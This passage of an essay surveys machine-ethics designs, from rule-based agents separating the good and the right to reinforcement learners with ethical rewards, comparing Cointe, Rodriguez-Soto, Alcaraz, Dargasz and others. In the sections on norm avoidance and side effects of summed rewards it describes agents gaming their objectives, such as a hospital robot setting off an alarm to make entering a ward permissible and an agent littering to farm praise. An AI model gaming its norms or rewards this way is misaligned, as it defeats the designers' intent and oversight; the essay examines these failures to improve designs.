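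Alpha can win even if unchanged patients do not count as good. If the program counted only violations and gave no credit for a cure or survival, the sums would be −20, −25 and −30. Act utilitarianism would still permit only Alpha, although all three treatments would fail the test of benefits versus costs. Alpha wins in both cases because a cure counts for no more than being left ill. Under the published rule, the sum for 100 patients is always 100 minus twice the number killed, so the treatment with the fewest deaths wins however many patients it cures.

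This is a defensible account of the right to life, since leaving a patient ill respects that right as much as curing the patient does. But it is a poor account of everything a doctor should care about. If the doctor could also choose to give no treatment, and the program counted this as an event involving all 100 patients, the sum would be 100, more than for any of the treatments. With helpfulness as the good, giving no treatment would score 0 and Gamma would still score highest.

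The rule gives worse results when the designer includes more than one right. Suppose the agent recognises rights to life, property and privacy, all with the same weight. Under the published rules, a killing that violates only the right to life counts as bad once and good twice, so its weight is +1 per victim. The designer can avoid this by giving life more weight than the other rights combined, or by allowing events to be neutral towards a right. The problem does not appear in the treatment case because that case includes only one right.

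### Which side "do not lie" belongs on

Cointe and colleagues word their moral rules as evaluations ("Lying is evil") and as commands ("don't lie"), and store both kinds in the theory of the good, along with professional codes. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, a later paper on the same model, still defines the theory of the good by values and moral rules. Berreby and colleagues treat the claim that lying is unethical as a typical deontological rule, which would belong to the deontological specifications in their model of the Right.

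Hurka's definition supports Berreby and colleagues, because it makes "lying is wrong" a claim about the right. Claims about value can still have implications for lying without forbidding it. If knowledge is good, a lie that keeps someone from the truth prevents a good. If virtue is good, an honest character may be good too. Hurka describes a view on which virtue is a fitting attitude to other goods and evils, such as caring about other people's knowledge for its own sake.

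Where a design puts its moral rules affects what happens when a designer replaces the theory of the good. In the treatment case, the doctor can replace helpfulness with the right to life, and the ban on killing stays in force. In the 2016 model, the prohibition principle rules out whatever a moral rule forbids, and those rules are in the theory of the good. A designer who replaces that theory also replaces the list of prohibitions, because the principle doesn't specify any itself.

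The 2017 framework can also treat lying as bad in either the theory of the good or the theory of the right, with different results. Suppose the agent can tell one lie that will stop two other people from lying. If honesty is a value, each lie is a bad event with a weight, and act utilitarianism permits the agent's lie because one lie is better than two. If the designer writes a ban on the agent's own lies into the deontological specifications, the lie is impermissible however many lies it would prevent.

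Both designs include deontic ideas in the theory of the good. Boissier and colleagues define moral values partly in terms of duties and rights, so a designer needs some account of the right before storing any moral rules.

Berreby and colleagues have a similar difficulty with rights. They warn that rights and "the Right" are "false friends", but they adopt a definition of a right as a justified claim that determines what others should do or need not do, and a claim about what others should do is deontic. The prohibition on killing therefore appears on both sides in the treatment case. It rules out all three treatments as a code of conduct, but it also has a weight as a right within the theory of the good, where the patients who survive can outweigh the 20 whom Alpha kills. Berreby and colleagues take this approach from what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights",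 which he described in order to reject.

The best defence of the 2016 placement is that "lying is bad" can be an evaluation rather than a final verdict. People often say that a lie was bad but that the person was right to tell it. The first remark assesses the lie in one respect, and the second concerns what the person should have done, all things considered. Similarly, an ethical principle can override a moral rule's label of "immoral", as it did for the starving orphan. The format fits this reading, since a moral rule ends with a label such as "immoral" or "quite good". Boissier and colleagues likewise define morals as attaching good or bad labels to combinations of actions and contexts. An agent that kept the label could also report that it had done something bad for a good reason.

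The defence works better for "lying is evil" than for "don't lie", which is a command and leaves less room for a verdict in favour of lying. Under the prohibition principle, a single forbidding rule is also enough to reject an action, so the rule's label works as a prohibition.

Even for "lying is evil", the defence does not show that moral rules belong to the good in the philosophical sense. Ross made much the same distinction between a consideration that counts against an act and a verdict on the whole act, but his prima facie duties were part of his account of the right. The 2016 model therefore separates the considerations that bear on an action from the final decision about it. This division is useful in a program, but it differs from the one Hurka describes between the value of states of affairs and the rightness of conduct.

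### A moral theory in a single list

Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, describe whole moral theories without dividing them into the good and the right. They wanted to let people and businesses choose the theory a machine applies on their behalf. Their model, Genet (short for "general ethical theory"), stores each theory as labelled fields in a small XML file. They wrote base files for utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and Christian divine command theory, and users can create personal versions of these.

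A Genet file records whom the machine is reasoning for, which kinds of beings count morally, and how much weight to give requests from people who are drunk or grieving. The moral theory itself consists of a true-or-false field for whether consequences are what matters, and a list of principles. Each principle has a subject and a mark for good or bad. The divine command file includes this line:

```
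<principle morality="false" subject="patients" specification="lie"/>
```

One line, marked `true`, means that it is wrong to lie to anyone who counts morally, other than the agent itself. The utilitarian file uses the same kind of line to mean that satisfying people's need for safety is good. A claim about conduct and a claim about value therefore have the same form. Egoism uses the same list as utilitarianism but changes the subject from everyone to the agent alone.

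The format is easy to read and edit, but it doesn't specify how to use the list. The utilitarian file contains five human needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, all marked as good. It contains no instruction to satisfy them as much as possible, and no method for trading one person's safety against another's esteem. A separate reasoning program has to supply both, and in doing so it supplies a theory of the right. The true-or-false field determines whether that program treats the principles as outcomes to promote or as kinds of action to perform or avoid. The design still relies on the distinction between the good and the right, which the field and the reasoning program have to implement.

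Rautenbach and Keet tested the files by constructing arguments of the kind a reasoning program might produce. In one case, Mia, an alcoholic who is 85 per cent drunk, tells her care robot to bring her another drink. If the robot reasons from her egoism, it refuses, because the drink would harm her health and her request carries no weight once she is past the 30 per cent limit in her file. If it reasons from her Kantianism, it serves her, because refusing would treat her as a means to its own goal of healing her. Her Kantian file also sets a limit, 50 per cent, but the Kantian argument does not mention it. The answers therefore differ partly because of how Rautenbach and Keet reasoned with the files, not only because of the theories in them.

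Genet also has no ranking or weights for principles. In an example from Rautenbach and Keet, an axe murderer asks a Christian divine command theorist where the theorist's mother is. He compromises a commandment whether he lies or tells the truth and gets her killed. Rautenbach and Keet do not allow exceptions to principles, because they think an exception for saving a life would lead to others for lesser harms, until the principle was useless. For now, the machine would report the conflict to its user without reaching a decision. They suggest weighting or ordering the principles as a future extension, which would put into the file part of what the 2016 model keeps in its theory of the right.

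## The split in agents that learn

The agents described so far reason from statements that a designer wrote. An agent can also learn its behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each one. It uses these rewards to learn a policy, which specifies an action for every situation, so as to maximise its reward over time. A designer who wants a learning agent to distinguish the good from the right must either express both as numbers or keep one of them outside the learning process.

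### Norms and praise as separate rewards

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, conclude that an action needs both a normative assessment, of whether it is required, permitted or prohibited, and an evaluative one, of how praiseworthy or blameworthy it is. They express both as numbers. In their account, older moral theories sorted actions into obligatory ones, which are good, prohibited ones, which are bad, and permitted ones, which are neither. This leaves out supererogatory acts, such as acts of charity, which are good to do but not required.

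They define a moral value as a pair:

$$v = \langle N_v, E_v \rangle, \qquad E_v : A \to [-1, 1].$$

$N_v$ is a set of norms that each prohibit, permit or oblige an action. $E_v$ gives each action a score, from −1 for strongly demoting the value to 1 for strongly promoting it. Cointe and colleagues store prohibitions and evaluations together in the theory of the good, while Berreby and colleagues divide them between the theory of the good and the theory of the right. Here each moral value has both parts, so civility has its own norms and its own scale of praise.

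The two halves depend on each other, because a prohibited action must have a negative score and an obligatory one must score at least zero. A designer therefore cannot describe a lie as prohibited if it promotes honesty overall by stopping two other lies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also assume that the norms never contradict each other, which removes the conflicts that a ranking of principles is meant to settle. To defend this assumption, they cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

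The pair becomes two rewards, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $a$ the action:

$$R_N(s,a) = \sum_{n \in N_v} P_n(s,a), \qquad R_E(s,a) = \max(0, E_v(a)).$$

$P_n$ is −1 if the action breaks norm $n$ in that state and 0 otherwise. The normative reward $R_N$ is therefore never positive, while the evaluative reward $R_E$ only adds credit for praiseworthy actions. An action that is blameworthy but permitted earns 0 from both, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did not want to restrict the agent further. A third reward, $R_0$, measures progress on the agent's own task. An environment with several such rewards is called a multi-objective Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

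Their example is a small game about civility. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which hurts another pedestrian if it hits him, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent's own task gives a reward of 20 at the destination and −1 everywhere else. Hitting the pedestrian breaks a norm and brings a penalty of 1, while using the bin earns 1 in praise. Throwing the rubbish where it hits nobody is permitted and earns nothing.

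### The ethical embedding

Most learning algorithms maximise a single reward, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues combine the three into one. They call this step the ethical embedding:

$$R = R_0 + w_e (R_N + R_E).$$

The designer has to find an ethical weight $w_e$ large enough that the best policy under the combined reward is also the one the designer wants. A policy counts as *ethical* if it never breaks a norm and collects the most praise possible. The *ethical-optimal* policies are the ethical policies that do best on the agent's own task.

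The search for the weight starts by computing the convex hull, the set of policies that are best under at least one positive weighting of the task against ethics. The hull contains three policies in the civility game.

| Policy | Own task | Norms | Praise | Best when $w_e$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 | below 5.2 |
| Only obey the norm | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
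| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The numbers are expected totals in which later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.7, so praise worth 1 is worth about 0.24 four steps later. The algorithm takes the policy with the highest ethical total and the runner-up, and finds the weight at which they tie:

$$0.59 + 0.24\,w_e > 1.43 + 0.12\,w_e \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w_e > 7.$$

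An agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to take the rubbish to the bin when the weight was 7.1. Its total for its own task settled at 0.59 in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

The weight has meaning only relative to the size of the rewards. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, an earlier paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, uses 10 for praise and −10 for punishment in a version of the same game, where a weight above 0.7 is enough.

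Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a suitable weight exists in every finite environment that has at least one ethical policy. An ethical policy has a higher ethical total than any unethical one, so a large enough weight makes this difference bigger than anything the agent could gain on its own task by acting unethically.

Weighted sums do not always work this well. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) point out in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* that some reasonable compromises between objectives are not optimal under any weighting. They explain that the embedding avoids this difficulty because an ethical policy maximises the ethical objective completely instead of compromising, so it would be optimal if the agent's own task had a weight of zero.

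The guarantee covers the policy the agent ends up with, but not its conduct while it is learning. An agent that learns by trial and error can still break the norms and discovers the penalty by incurring it, which is harmless in a simulated street.

### Must each part be optimal, or only the sum?

By the definition of an ethical policy, each part has to be optimal separately. Writing $V_N$ and $V_E$ for a policy's totals of punishment and praise, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require

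$$V_N = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad V_E = \max_{\pi} V_E^{\pi},$$

where the maximum is over all policies $\pi$. The learner, however, receives only the sum $R_N + R_E$, multiplied by a single weight.

The proof that these are equivalent assumes that at least one ethical policy exists. Suppose one does, and its praise total is $M$. Its ethical sum is then $0 + M = M$. A policy that breaks a norm has a negative $V_N$ and at most $M$ in praise, so its sum is lower. A policy that breaks no norm but earns less praise also has a lower sum. Only a policy that is optimal in both parts can reach $M$.

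Without the condition, praise can outweigh the penalty for a violation. Suppose a robot delivers meals for a charity until the evening. Each meal earns 1 in praise, and each violation of a norm against driving through a private garden carries a penalty of 1. The robot can deliver three meals by road, or five if it crosses the garden once. The example leaves out discounting and the robot's own task.

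| Route | Norms | Praise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Garden | −1 | 5 | 4 |

The sum is higher for the garden. Raising the ethical weight does not help, because it multiplies both parts. At a weight of 1,000, the totals are 3,000 for the road and 4,000 for the garden.

Neither route is ethical by the definition, because the road breaks no norm but earns less than the maximum praise of 5, and the garden breaks a norm. No ethical policy exists, so the theorem doesn't apply and the embedding has no guarantee.

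Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare their condition to the maxim that "ought implies can", but the condition is much stronger. The robot can easily obey the norm by staying on the road, but it then earns less praise than a robot that breaks the norm. The condition therefore holds only where breaking a norm would never earn more praise, which excludes the cases where the good and the right conflict.

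This is odd because, in the earlier paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say they use two ethical rewards to prevent an agent from accumulating praiseworthy acts while disregarding some of its norms. The meal robot behaves in this way. Their general formula allows a separate weight for each ethical reward, but they show that the two weights can be equal without loss of generality, a result that also depends on the condition.

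Unequal weights would solve the robot's problem. The road scores higher if $3w_E > 5w_E - w_N$, so the weight on norms must be more than twice the weight on praise. The designer would also need a different definition of an ethical policy, such as the policy that earns the most praise among those that break the fewest norms. This definition puts the right before the good in something like Rawls's sense, since no amount of praise could justify a violation.

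### Side effects of adding up rewards

The evaluative reward was meant to allow for acts that go beyond duty. But a policy counts as ethical only if it earns the most praise possible, so going beyond duty becomes a requirement. In the civility game, an agent that throws rubbish aside only when nobody is in the way breaks no norm but still doesn't count as ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues grant that the definition may seem too restrictive, but defend it as necessary for the guarantee. A designer who wants only dutiful behaviour could use a weight of 6, which is in the range where the best policy is to obey the norm and otherwise get to work.

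Praise that adds up over time can also reward the wrong behaviour. In a version of the game where dropping litter is blameworthy but permitted, littering would carry no penalty and each trip to the bin would earn 1 unit of praise. An agent that kept dropping litter and clearing it up would collect more praise than one that kept the street clean, and only the first could meet the definition of ethical. Prohibiting litter would remove the incentive, because each penalty would cancel the praise that follows. But only an agent that litters could then earn the most praise, so no policy would be ethical and the guarantee would no longer apply.

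A penalty also differs from a constraint in the sense of a prohibition that holds even where breaking it would lead to fewer breaches overall. An agent that minimises penalties will break a norm once to avoid having to break it twice later. Discounting can reverse this. With the factor of 0.7 from the civility game, a violation three steps from now has 0.343 times the weight of one today, so the agent would accept two of them to avoid one now. These effects matter only when the agent cannot avoid every violation without giving up praise, which is when people most want to know what it will do.

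### Several agents and several values

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extend the embedding to groups, applying it to a game in which agents gather apples to survive and some gather better than others. The designers added a donation box from which any agent can take apples, and an ethical reward for beneficence. Each agent learned separately when to donate and when to take, and together they made up for the inequality well enough for all to survive. The method covers situations in which only some of the agents need to act, as when one of many bystanders has to pull a drowning person from a pond.

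In this paper the ethical rewards are an input, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that the designer of the environment does not have to choose them. This simplifies the mathematics, but someone still has to make most of the moral decisions outside the method, such as how much reward an agent should get for donating an apple.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several moral values at once. It puts the values in a strict order instead of dividing each one into norms and praise. The agent maximises the reward for the highest value, then the reward for the next one, and so on. This ranking is much like the one Robin Hood has in the 2016 model, except that it ranks values instead of ethical principles.

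### Judges outside the learner

A designer can also leave the moral reasoning to a separate program and give the learner only the result. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) describes an earlier framework of this kind, called AJAR ("a judging agents-based RL-framework"). A judging component assesses whether the agent acted well or badly by a designated moral value. The framework turns this judgment into a number and combines it with the reward for the main task, and the learner optimises the combined reward.

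The moral knowledge stays in symbolic form, where people can read and revise it, while the learner handles large and uncertain environments. This separates the two more cleanly than the ethical embedding does, because nobody has to write the norms directly as rewards. But just as little moral information reaches the learner. The framework turns each judgment into a number and combines it with the task reward, so the learner cannot distinguish an action that was wrong but useful from one that was harmless and slightly less useful.

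Other hybrid designs treat norms as more than one term in a sum. In a framework by Neufeld that Alcaraz describes, the environment labels each state, and a component uses the labels to determine whether the agent has violated a norm. The agent then learns a policy that gives compliance priority over its task. Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, has advisors that represent different stakeholders. They exchange arguments about whether a norm, such as one against speeding, applies in the current context, and the learner trains under their supervision.

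Keeping the norms apart from the learner creates a weakness that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. Many norms have exceptions, and an agent that learns by trial and error may learn to trigger them. Suppose a hospital robot may not enter a ward unless an alarm is ringing. If the quickest route goes through the ward, the robot may learn to set off the alarm. The judge would find no violation, because the norm did not apply while the alarm was ringing. Alcaraz compares the problem to reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing what the designer intended.

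The 2016 model is less prone to this problem because an agent that considers one action at a time has little chance to arrange the situation in advance. A learner is trained on whole sequences of actions, so it can benefit from an early step that makes a later one permissible. Presumably the remedy is for the judge to check how the exception arose as well as whether it holds.

### Learning reasons

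Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, goes further and removes the moral decision from the reward altogether. She argues that using rewards to teach ethical behaviour tends to commit a designer to consequentialism, because rewards are assigned to the outcomes of actions. This criticism fits some rewards less well than others. In the civility game, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is assigned to an act in a situation, and it becomes something like a consequence only because the agent adds it to its other rewards.

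Her agent has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom it could push into the river by colliding with them, and people already in the water, who will drown unless it rescues them. The agent uses default rules, which lead from a fact to an obligation but can give way to other rules:

$$\delta_1 : D \to \varphi_R, \qquad \delta_2 : B \to \varphi_C.$$

$D$ is the fact that someone is in the water, and $\varphi_R$ is the obligation to rescue. $B$ is the fact that someone is on the bridge, and $\varphi_C$ is the obligation not to push anyone in. If both facts hold and the agent cannot meet both obligations, a priority between the rules determines which one it follows. Dargasz takes this logic from the philosopher John Horty. The logic includes a priority between rules and a way for one rule to yield to another, both of which the moral rules of the 2016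 model lack.

The agent does not start with these rules. At first it may walk past a drowning person, because it has no rule connecting the drowning to an obligation. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells the agent that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. It learns priorities in the same way, from feedback on particular cases. The agent thus acquires rules that people can read, whereas the agent in the civility game acquires only a tendency to act.

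Rewards have a smaller role in this design, which uses them only to teach the agent how to carry out a rescue. A rescue takes skill, so the agent learns it by ordinary reinforcement learning, but rules determine whether it should attempt one. Dargasz treats the duty not to push people as a constraint and proposes to enforce it with a shield, a component that blocks forbidden actions before the agent can perform them.

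In Dargasz's account, an agent built this way acts justifiably when its behaviour conforms to obligations it has inferred by sound reasoning. It can also apply a rule in new places where the same facts hold, and cite the fact that gave it a reason. Her prototype learned rules from feedback and then acted on them. She calls this promising but also reports limitations. The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the tests show that an agent can recover rules someone has already written, but not how well it would do with human judges who disagree or change their minds.

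Dargasz suggests that an agent which has learned to put rescue first, and pushes one person off the bridge to save another, is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, since the agent puts someone in mortal danger to carry out a rescue. The architecture ensures soundness only in the sense that the behaviour follows from the agent's rules and priorities. As with Robin Hood's ranking, nothing in it shows that the priorities are right.

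The default rules also derive obligations directly from facts, without a theory of the good. The fact $D$ is the same whether one person is in the water or ten, and whether a rescue is nearly certain to succeed or nearly hopeless. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a criticism of her own framework. One of her proposals for future work is to use expected outcomes to set the priorities among reasons, which would bring back some account of how good or bad an outcome is.

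### What a reward can represent

The disagreement over rewards is partly about what sort of thing a reward is. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) approach this by comparing the parts of a reinforcement learner with several classes of normative concept, including the evaluative and the deontic. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of normative domains such as morality and self-interest.

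Evaluative concepts come in degrees, since one outcome can be better or much better than another, and some outcomes are neutral. Deontic concepts do not, because an action is either permitted or not. Since a reward is a number and so comes in degrees, Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that it cannot represent a deontic concept. It could represent how good or bad an action is in some respect, or a reason for or against the action. Rightness applies only at the level of the policy, where an action is right, relative to a given reward function, if it belongs to a policy that maximises total reward.

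On this analysis, the "normative reward" in the civility game is misnamed. It represents hitting the pedestrian as bad to degree 1, which is an evaluative claim even if the designer meant it as a prohibition. The prohibition appears, if at all, in the policy that the agent learns. This explains why praise could outweigh the violation in the meal robot example. Both rewards were amounts of goodness or badness, and nothing in the sum marked one as a limit on the other.

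A reinforcement learner closely matches a teleological theory in Rawls's sense. The reward function defines the good, and the instruction to maximise reward defines the right. The match is imperfect when the reward includes penalties for breaking norms, because those penalties are based on prohibitions, and Rawls requires a teleological theory to define the good independently of the right.

Knoks and Slavkovik doubt both of the remaining interpretations. There are usually several reasons of different kinds for and against an action, but a reward is a single number. Similarly, an action can be good in one respect and bad in another. Smoking, for example, gives immediate pleasure but damages health. A single reward can represent only one of these respects. Using separate rewards for separate values reduces the problem, and they find this the most promising part of the 2026 work of Rodriguez-Soto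 and colleagues.

But they object to the fixed order of the values there. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child, but it doesn't follow that a child's welfare outranks promises in every situation. They also object that the list of moral values includes "achievement", which stands for the agent's own task and can be ranked anywhere except first. If it outranks a moral value, the designers have trained the agent to put its task ahead of morality in some cases. This objection doesn't apply to the 2022 version, in which the task reward is separate and the ethical weight overrides it.

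### When behaviour counts as moral

Knoks and Slavkovik also propose a criterion for calling a learner's behaviour moral. The designer must supply a moral reward function separate from the one for the agent's own goals, and the behaviour must belong to a policy that maximises this moral function. The ethical embedding meets this criterion, provided that the designer keeps the original ethical rewards. Someone who saw only the combined reward could not tell which part was about civility and which was about getting to work on time.

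Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts by inferring rewards from demonstrations of the desired play. The inferred rewards include about −0.97 for eating a ghost, but also rewards for succeeding at the game, so a policy trained on them mixes moral behavior with good play. Another component switches between this policy and one trained only to win. The agent can avoid eating ghosts, but Knoks and Slavkovik find no principled basis for calling this moral, because no reward function in the system represents morality alone.

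Meeting the criterion does not make an agent's conduct good. In a paper by Abel and colleagues, an agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake or to kill them. It can ask a companion, and the best policy is to ask and then do whatever turns out to be ethical. In one possible state, killing three people has a reward of 3. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that moral concepts apply to the example because it has a clearly labelled ethical utility function, though they call its moral theory very odd. In the state where killing has the highest reward, killing is the morally right act according to that function.

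The criterion therefore identifies the standard for judging an agent without assessing that standard. It is useful for a designer who wants to know what a claim of "moral behaviour" means. But it seems too narrow as a general definition, because Dargasz's agent takes its obligations from rules and needs no moral reward function to decide whether to attempt a rescue. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that when designers stipulate a set of norms, it is natural to call compliance with them moral. They also favour designs that explain an overall verdict by the reasons behind it, which is easier for an agent with a list of reasons than for one whose only explanation is that it maximised the reward.

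### Dispositions that survive a change of incentives

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that rules written in advance are brittle in ambiguous or changing situations and produce compliance without lasting habits. They also object to single rewards, which they say compress many moral considerations into one number, hiding the trade-offs and encouraging agents to exploit the measure. They propose treating virtues as stable features of a policy and testing whether those features persist when the incentives or the other agents change.

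The civility game shows why such a test is informative. Suppose the designer has set the ethical weight at 7.1, and the rewards for getting to work then increase tenfold. The totals for the three policies become 43.2 for throwing the rubbish regardless, 15.2 for only obeying the norm and 7.6 for using the bin, so the agent will stop being civil if it goes on learning. The designer can run the algorithm again and find that the weight must now exceed 70, but the agent was civil only while the weight was high enough relative to the other rewards.

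Some of the methods that Ghasemi and Crowley recommend are open to a similar complaint. In affinity-based learning, which other researchers developed, the designer writes down a policy that a virtuous agent might tend towards and penalises the learner for departing from it:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L.$$

$L$ measures the distance between the learned policy and the virtuous one, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. In a simple game based on *Papers, Please*, in which the player may be arrested, a larger $\lambda$ made the agent choose the virtuous action more often, whatever the probability of arrest. This is some evidence of stability. But the penalty is still one term in a sum, so a large enough reward could presumably outweigh it. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any such method can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single number, and suggest this may be a structural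 limit of standard reinforcement learning.

They also outline an architecture that uses more than one moral theory. A "deontic guard" first removes any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A router then passes the decision to either a virtue-based or a utilitarian policy, depending on the context. The meal robot had no such guard. With one, praise could not make up for breaking a non-negotiable rule, because the action would already have been removed. The guard also brings back the fixed rules that Ghasemi and Crowley call brittle, though only for the most serious cases. The proposal is a conceptual sketch, and they have not tested whether a router could learn when character should matter more than outcomes.

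### Human feedback and language models

Developers often train language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and a reward derived from their ratings steers further training. Knoks and Slavkovik cite Conitzer and colleagues' suggestion that this is becoming the dominant approach to moral behaviour in learning agents. Knoks and Slavkovik object that such behaviour may not carry over to new environments and that the agent cannot justify it.

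Preference feedback mixes judgments about what is good with judgments about what is right before training begins. A rater may prefer one answer because they think it is more helpful or because they think the other should never have been given, and the recorded preference is the same in both cases. A developer can instruct raters to separate values to be weighed from rules that are not to be weighed, but the distinction may still disappear when their judgments become a single score.

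Experiments could test whether a trained model has kept the distinction between the good and the right. Supererogatory acts, which are good but not required, would make good test cases. Most people think that giving a kidney to a stranger is better than keeping it, but that keeping it is permissible. If a model based its judgments of what is permissible only on its judgments of what is better, it would tend to judge keeping the kidney wrong. A model that judged donating better and keeping the kidney permissible would pass this test, although it might only be repeating a common opinion. A more demanding test would use unfamiliar cases and examine the model's actions as well as its stated judgments.

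## What separating the two parts makes possible

Cointe and colleagues expected that separating the theory of the good from the theory of the right would let a designer replace one without changing the other, and write many moral theories in one format. They also expected that people who are not specialists in artificial intelligence would be able to configure the agent. The agent would be able to explain a decision by citing the value, rule and principle behind it, and two agents that disagreed would be able to find out whether they differed in their values or in their principles. Most of the evidence comes from the share-trading agents, the fullest application of the model.

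### The trading agents

Cointe and colleagues simulated a market in which agents buy shares, sell shares, or cancel unfilled orders. Every minute, the agents receive statistics on each company's shares, including the average price over the last 20 and 40 minutes. Each agent starts with a random set of assets worth about €500.

Ten agents per company place random orders to keep the market active. Eight speculative agents buy a share when its 20-minute average price is above its 40-minute average, and otherwise sell it. If the price is more than two standard deviations from the 20-minute average, they do the opposite. Two ethical agents use the same strategy, but only to work out which trades are desirable.

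The ethical agents' theory of the good contains the environmental values and moral rule described earlier, applied to facts about companies such as EDF's nuclear production and the FSC label held by Legrand, which makes electrical equipment. Their theory of the right consists of three principles, with the most preferred first:

1. A trade is right if it is possible, desirable and moral, and not immoral.
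2. A trade is right if it is possible and desirable, and not immoral.
3. A trade is right if it is possible and moral, and neither immoral nor undesirable.

The agents therefore look first for a trade that is both profitable and moral, and then for any profitable trade that is not immoral. They make a moral trade without a financial reason only if they find neither.

The earlier Robin Hood program gave one verdict on a fixed situation, using beliefs its designers had typed in by hand. For the market, they used JaCaMo, a platform for building systems of many agents. The trading agents get their beliefs from the market, and those beliefs keep changing. Each agent passes the rightful action to its ordinary BDI deliberation, which turns it into an intention. The resulting trade changes what all the agents see next, and the process repeats.

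For their French article, Cointe and colleagues ran a larger version with ten ethical, ten speculative and fifty random agents. They also added a fourth principle, ranked above the other three and adapted from a logic program for Aristotelian ethics. The table shows the ethical agents' trades over ten sessions.

| Company | Purchases | Sales | Share of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB Science | 6,242 | 5,928 | 23% |
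| Accor | 7,665 | 7,349 | 29% |
| EDF | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Legrand | 12,948 | 12,284 | 48% |

The agents' avoidance of EDF is the clearest result, but it does not depend on the ranking of the three original principles, because all of them exclude immoral trades. The agents also never sold EDF shares, so an agent that started with some kept them to the end, which an investor opposed to nuclear power is unlikely to want. This happened because the theory of the good classifies trading in nuclear companies as immoral, while the investor presumably objects to owning them.

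The Legrand figures are similarly odd, because selling a certified company's shares counts as moral, just as buying them does, and the sales nearly cancel out the purchases. It is also unclear how much of this trading the label caused, because Cointe and colleagues do not report the trades of the speculative agents, which used the same strategy in the same sessions. If those agents also traded Legrand most, perhaps because its price movements triggered the strategy more often, the moral rule would explain less of the result.

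More than half of the ethical agents' trades were in AB Science and Accor, companies unconnected with any of the agents' values or moral rules. Under the second principle, any profitable trade without an "immoral" label is acceptable, and these trades had no label.

Two comparisons would have made the experiment more informative. The first would compare the ethical agents with a "hedonic" agent that Cointe and colleagues describe. This agent runs the whole process with no values or moral rules and a single principle of following its desires, so the comparison would isolate the effect of the moral knowledge and the principles that use it. The second would test the separation itself by comparing the ethical agents with an agent without separate parts, such as a speculative agent that never trades EDF and puts Legrand first. That agent would probably behave much like the ethical agents. Cointe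 and colleagues report neither comparison. They call the French version a proof of concept, which seems right, and *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* describes its market simulation the same way.

They also leave open how much the ethical agents lose in returns. Bonnet's *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents* (2023) describes a design by Svegliato and colleagues that comes closer to answering this. It adds ethical constraints to an ordinary planning problem, has proofs of optimality, and evaluates agents by the "price of morality", roughly how much task performance they give up to comply. The design provides this measure without separating the part that holds moral rules from the part that holds ethical principles, which Bonnet calls morality and ethics. He lists the lack of separation as a drawback.

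### Replacing one part

The treatment case is the best demonstration of replacement. Berreby and colleagues replaced helpfulness with the right to life and kept the same eight tests. *Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique* (2021) reports that learning agents in a simulated energy grid adapted when the rules of the agents judging them changed.

Cointe and colleagues describe moral rules, values and principles as parameters of a general architecture, but they do not report replacing one part of the trading agents while keeping the other the same. The future work they list in the French article includes trying other principles and showing how the judgments vary. The market would have been a good place to start, since an agent with the second and third principles swapped would have the same values but would put a moral trade with no expected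 profit ahead of a profitable trade with no moral merit.

In one of their examples, an Islamic investor might exclude companies that sell prohibited goods, and might also prefer to deal with other Islamic agents. A designer could add the exclusion by replacing the environmental value supports with ones about prohibited goods. The principles could stay the same because they refer only to labels such as "immoral".

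The preference for certain partners would need more work because the agent cannot choose whom it trades with. An order in the simulated market specifies a price and a volume, and the market matches it with any suitable order on the other side. The designer would have to change the available actions, which belong to neither the theory of the good nor the theory of the right.

### Many theories in one format

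The evidence that one format can express many moral theories consists mostly of written examples. The 2016 examples were weakest on consequences, because a moral rule had no slot for what an action brings about. Bonnet presents a later version that has one:

$$\langle a, w, w', vc, mv \rangle.$$

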